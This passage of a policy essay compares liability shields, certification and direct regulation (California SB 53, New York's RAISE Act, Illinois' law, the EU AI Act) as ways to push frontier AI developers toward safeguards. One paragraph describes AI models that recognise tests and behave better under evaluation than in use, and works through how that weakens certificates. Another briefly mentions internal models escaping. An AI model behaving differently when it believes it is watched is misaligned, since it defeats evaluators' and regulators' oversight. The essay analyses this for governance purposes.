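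Competition can make certifiers more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars. Ball's competing certifiers would have the same incentive. A legislature could keep several certifiers but assign them by lottery, as in Gujarat. But with only a handful of frontier developers, each certifier could still lose a large part of its future work by offending one client.

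Tests of the model itself are harder to fake than documents, but they can also mislead. Some frontier models suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when their software detected an emissions test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI developer might in good faith submit a model that behaves differently under test.

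Suppose half of the models that developers submit are safe, and a test passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. A model that passes then has about an 83% chance of being safe. If unsafe models recognise the test and 70% of them pass, that chance drops to about 58%, only slightly above the 50% chance before the test. The certificate would look the same in both cases. Conditions about physical security or staff access avoid this problem, because an auditor can check a lock or an access log without relying on the model's behaviour.

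### Whether a government would really refuse

A government may hesitate to withhold protection from a company it depends on. In 2012 American prosecutors considered charging the bank HSBC over money laundering. If convicted, it could have lost the right to operate in the United States, and British officials warned that this might destabilise the financial system. The Justice Department settled for $1.9 billion instead. According to a later report by congressional staff, the department's leaders had overruled a recommendation to prosecute. A frontier developer whose models run in government departments, hospitals and the armed forces could expect similar caution.

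A statute could remove officials' choice over whether to withhold the liability shield by automatically denying it to any developer without a current certificate. Officials would then have to act to save the company rather than to punish it. But the pressure would move to whoever issues the certificate. A certifier who knew that refusing would expose a vital company to ruinous lawsuits might find a reason to approve it.

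Private lawsuits help with checking safeguards because the developer's opponent has a reason to point out any that are missing. They work best for liability shields, since injured people will look for any lapse that lets them sue. A company accused of infringing a developer's patent has the same motive. Nobody has a comparable reason to challenge a tax deduction, so officials would have to enforce that condition. However, a developer can pay the plaintiff to settle before a judge makes any finding.

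Congress can still protect a company from private lawsuits. After newspapers revealed that American phone companies had helped the government monitor communications without warrants, customers filed about 40 lawsuits. In 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, and judges dismissed the cases. The government had wanted the companies' help and expected to need it again.

A smaller penalty may deter more if the government is more willing to impose it. Suppose a developer without the safeguard could lose its whole $500 million shield, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the government will remove it. The expected loss is $100 million, too little to justify a safeguard that costs $200 million. If the law instead removed half the shield, and the developer thought there was a 90% chance of this happening, the expected loss would be $225 million and the developer would add the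 safeguard.

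## Comparison with direct regulation

By late 2026, three American states and the EU had adopted rules that directly regulate developers of the most capable AI models. The states' fines are tiny compared with the developers' revenue, and only the EU can order a model off the market.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report with each release and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than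 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. About every three months, these larger developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She complained that the original lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments borrowed much of California's wording but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,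 2026).

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a risk framework, report on each new model, report incidents | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | No |
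| Illinois (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

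None of the three states requires a particular safeguard. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little there. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is weaker than a licensing requirement, because New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) only requires the statement to list names, addresses, major owners and contacts. A developer that files nothing risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees it owes.

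The state laws have two larger gaps. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovers a theft may not have to report it until someone is harmed. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the fines apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold.

The EU's rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, among other duties (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

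The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), it may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers that ignore such a request. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it will usually act after release. A recall also can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

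### When losing a shield costs more than a fine

A developer that cares only about money adds a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table applies this rule to the $200 million safeguard and the liability shields in the earlier examples. Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026 is about $67 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion.

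| Consequence of skipping the safeguard | Cost to the developer | Chance needed to justify the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| State fine for a repeat violation | $3 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Loss of a shield that covers only Illinois | $20 million a year | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Loss of a nationwide shield | $500 million a year | 40% |
| Maximum EU fine on Anthropic | About $2 billion | 10% |

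The risk of losing the nationwide shield would outweigh a guaranteed $3 million fine if the developer thought it had even a 1% chance of losing the shield. A developer with $2 billion in assets, which values the same shield at $20 million, would have to think the chance was 15%. The risk of losing the shield outweighs the risk of the maximum EU fine only if the developer is over four times as likely to lose the shield as to pay the fine.

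The EU figure is an upper limit, and the Commission could fine a developer much less. The calculation also uses revenue from the previous financial year, so a fine in 2026 would depend on Anthropic's far smaller revenue in 2025.

State legislators chose these low fines. The California Legislature cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Even a $30 million fine wouldn't have justified paying for the safeguard. A developer that breaks the law can still lose customers or government contracts, which may worry it more than the fine.

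### Shavell's four criteria

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that whether lawsuits or safety rules control a danger better depends on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Suppose criminals steal a model and use it to make a pathogen that causes $1 trillion of harm. The developer knows most about the model, but a government may know more about how close terrorists are to making such a weapon. The developer can't pay $1 trillion, and it may never be sued, because investigators might not discover which model the criminals used. Running costs are the only criterion that favours lawsuits, since courts have nothing to do until harm occurs, whereas inspectors need salaries every year. But if inspections cost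 $20 million a year for each of ten developers, the total would be $200 million a year, while a single developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing this disaster creates an expected loss of $10 billion a year.

Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes its customers' files. The developer has records of thousands of complaints and knows what a fix would cost, while an official would have to guess. The developer can easily pay for the damage, and a business that loses $200,000 of work will probably sue, so liability gives the developer a good reason to fix the problem.

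A customer who loses $50 probably won't sue, and many consumer contracts forbid customers from suing as a group. If a million customers each lost $50, the developer might never have to pay for the $50 million in losses. A consumer protection agency could deal with them more cheaply than a million lawsuits could, so the choice between liability and regulation depends partly on the size of each person's loss as well as the total harm.

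Direct rules suit catastrophes and very small losses spread across many people, while liability works best for harms in between, where victims have enough at stake to sue and the developer can pay. Shavell found that governments broadly follow this pattern. They leave typical accidents mainly to the courts but directly regulate serious dangers to health and the environment.

Withholding a liability shield has the same weaknesses as liability, because the shield is worth only what the lawsuits would cost. Refusing to enforce contracts for computing power, by contrast, can cause a developer to lose its chips before anyone gets hurt, even if the developer could never pay for a disaster or nobody could trace the disaster back to it. By Shavell's criteria, refusing enforcement is closer to direct regulation, and it requires someone to check the safeguards in advance.

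### Adoption, staff and reach

Some bills that impose duties on AI developers have advanced further than bills that offer them legal protection, even though legislators might find it easier to offer a benefit. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in less than nine months, while the RISE Act still hasn't passed after almost a year and a half. The Illinois audit law passed the state's House unanimously, and only five senators opposed it, the Daily Herald reports. SB 3444, which offered developers legal protection, was still in committee that April.

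The state laws passed partly because they require so little. A more demanding California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, which wants Congress to override state rules. For now, three similar state laws may be enough to influence the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because frontier developers operate in all three states.

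Direct rules need experts to enforce them, though the state laws keep that burden small. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services and will charge large developers for its costs. Illinois relies on private auditors for much of the technical work. The EU has an AI Office with its own staff, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model under *Article 90* of the AI Act. Under a withholding law, judges could decide after an accident whether a developer had met the condition, and the government would not need to hire anyone. But if the government wanted to check safeguards before release, it would need the same experts as a regulator, unless the condition were easy to check.

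A state can also enforce direct rules before anything goes wrong, for example by fining a large developer that ignores its own framework, whereas a judge will look at the conditions of a liability shield only after somebody sues.

Developers can't opt out of a direct rule by giving up a legal protection. xAI holds no patents, but it would still have to follow a rule about securing model weights. A developer that publishes its weights has little use for trade secret protection, but it would also have to follow the rule. However, a developer that never operates in the United States or Europe and only posts its weights online may ignore both approaches.

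Startups are hard to influence through either direct regulation or the withholding of legal protections. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue avoids the state fines, and one with few assets has little reason to want a liability shield. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million even for a small company, which gives the Commission some leverage, but a startup that has spent everything on training may be unable to pay a large fine. An order to stop selling the model would still work.

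### The case for each approach

The case for direct rules is strongest for harms that nobody can undo or pay for. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a few organisations that run critical infrastructure so they could fix the flaws first. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone.

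The article, published before the EU's enforcement powers began, calls the EU's duties too vague because they don't specify how much a developer must reduce a risk. It recommends letting regulators test models before release and pause any that exceed a limit set in advance. Governments could also license the largest training runs, or make access to computing power depend on a risk assessment.

Withholding a liability shield from Anthropic would have been a poor substitute for a power to pause releases, because victims could have sued only after an attack and would have had to prove that the attackers used Mythos. Such a power has limits too. It wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally, which could also escape or help an employee do harm. Officials would need tests that a model can't recognise as tests, and a pause could delay software that helps people defend themselves.

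The best argument for withholding protections is that officials can't write good rules for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Ball estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, and he expects an expensive capability to cost roughly a tenth as much within 12 months. His opt-in plan would be an alternative to existing law, so developers could decline a certifier's unreasonable demands and keep working.

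Legislators also don't have to agree on how much a legal shield is worth, and it can become more valuable as a company grows. The EU gets a similar effect without a shield by tying its fines to revenue.

The option to decline is harder to defend for catastrophic risks. A developer that declines the legal protections may keep building a dangerous model, and the people the model might kill have no say in that choice. The state laws avoid some of Ball's objection by making each developer write its own framework and review it every year. This keeps the laws current but lets each developer decide how much safety is enough.

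### Using both

Governments can combine safety rules with liability. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that each company knows how much harm it could cause, while the regulator knows only the range across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone. A company facing only lawsuits chooses its spending on safety, x, to minimise

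x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

As before, p(x) is the chance of an accident, but q is now the chance that victims sue. The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

Suppose p(x) is $2 million divided by x. The best spending is then $200 million a year for a developer that could cause $20 billion of harm, and $400 million for one that could cause $80 billion. If there is one of each and the regulator can't tell them apart, its best single standard is about $316 million, which is too high for the safer developer and too low for the riskier one.

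If developers also face liability, with an 80% chance of a lawsuit and enough assets to pay, the riskier developer would choose to spend about $358 million without any rule. The regulator can therefore lower the standard to $200 million, which suits the safer developer, and rely on lawsuits to make the riskier one spend more.

If each developer had only $2 billion, the threat of lawsuits would lead it to spend just $57 million, so liability would add nothing to the regulator's $316 million standard. More generally, Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation is usually best, but that regulation alone does as well when companies have too little to lose or are too likely to escape a lawsuit.

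The EU's new Product Liability Directive links the two more closely. It applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims don't have to prove the developer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. This burden protects developers because outsiders can rarely show exactly what went wrong inside a model.

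A developer can lose that protection by breaking a mandatory safety rule. If the victim shows that the product broke a rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the developer can try to prove otherwise. The safety rule thus sets the standard, and breaking it weakens the developer's position in court, in addition to any fine. No official has to decide whether to withdraw the protection, because the victim can invoke the presumption.

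Suppose an AI health product injures 2,000 Europeans a year and each victim claims €100,000. If 20% of the claims succeed when victims must prove a defect, the developer pays €40 million a year. If breaking a safety rule raises the success rate to 70%, the developer pays €140 million. Obeying the rule saves the developer €100 million a year, even if it prevents no injuries. If the 2,000 injuries instead came from a single accident expected once in 20 years, obeying would save an average of only €5 million a year.

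The effect on frontier models is uncertain. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify by how much, so a victim may struggle to prove a breach. Courts will also have to decide whether that duty counts as a product safety rule. A breach of the Act's copyright rules wouldn't help someone injured by a chatbot. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for work, which would rule out many losses from cyberattacks on businesses.

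American courts can produce a similar result without a new directive. Judges often treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence, or as proof of it. The state AI laws don't give victims a new right to sue, but they leave existing claims in place, so someone injured by a model could point out that its developer had ignored its own published framework. A violation that carries a $1 million penalty could help the victim win a much larger judgment, though courts may disagree about whether a developer's duty to follow its own framework is the kind of safety law whose violation shows negligence.

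From 2028, the Illinois audits could also provide the evidence needed for a withholding law. Each large developer will have to publish a redacted version of its audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. Congress could create a liability shield and deny it to any developer whose latest audit found a serious breach. This would not require a separate inspection system. Insurers and suppliers of computing power could use the same reports.

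The audits would first need to become tougher. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The auditor also checks only whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year and keep its legal protection.
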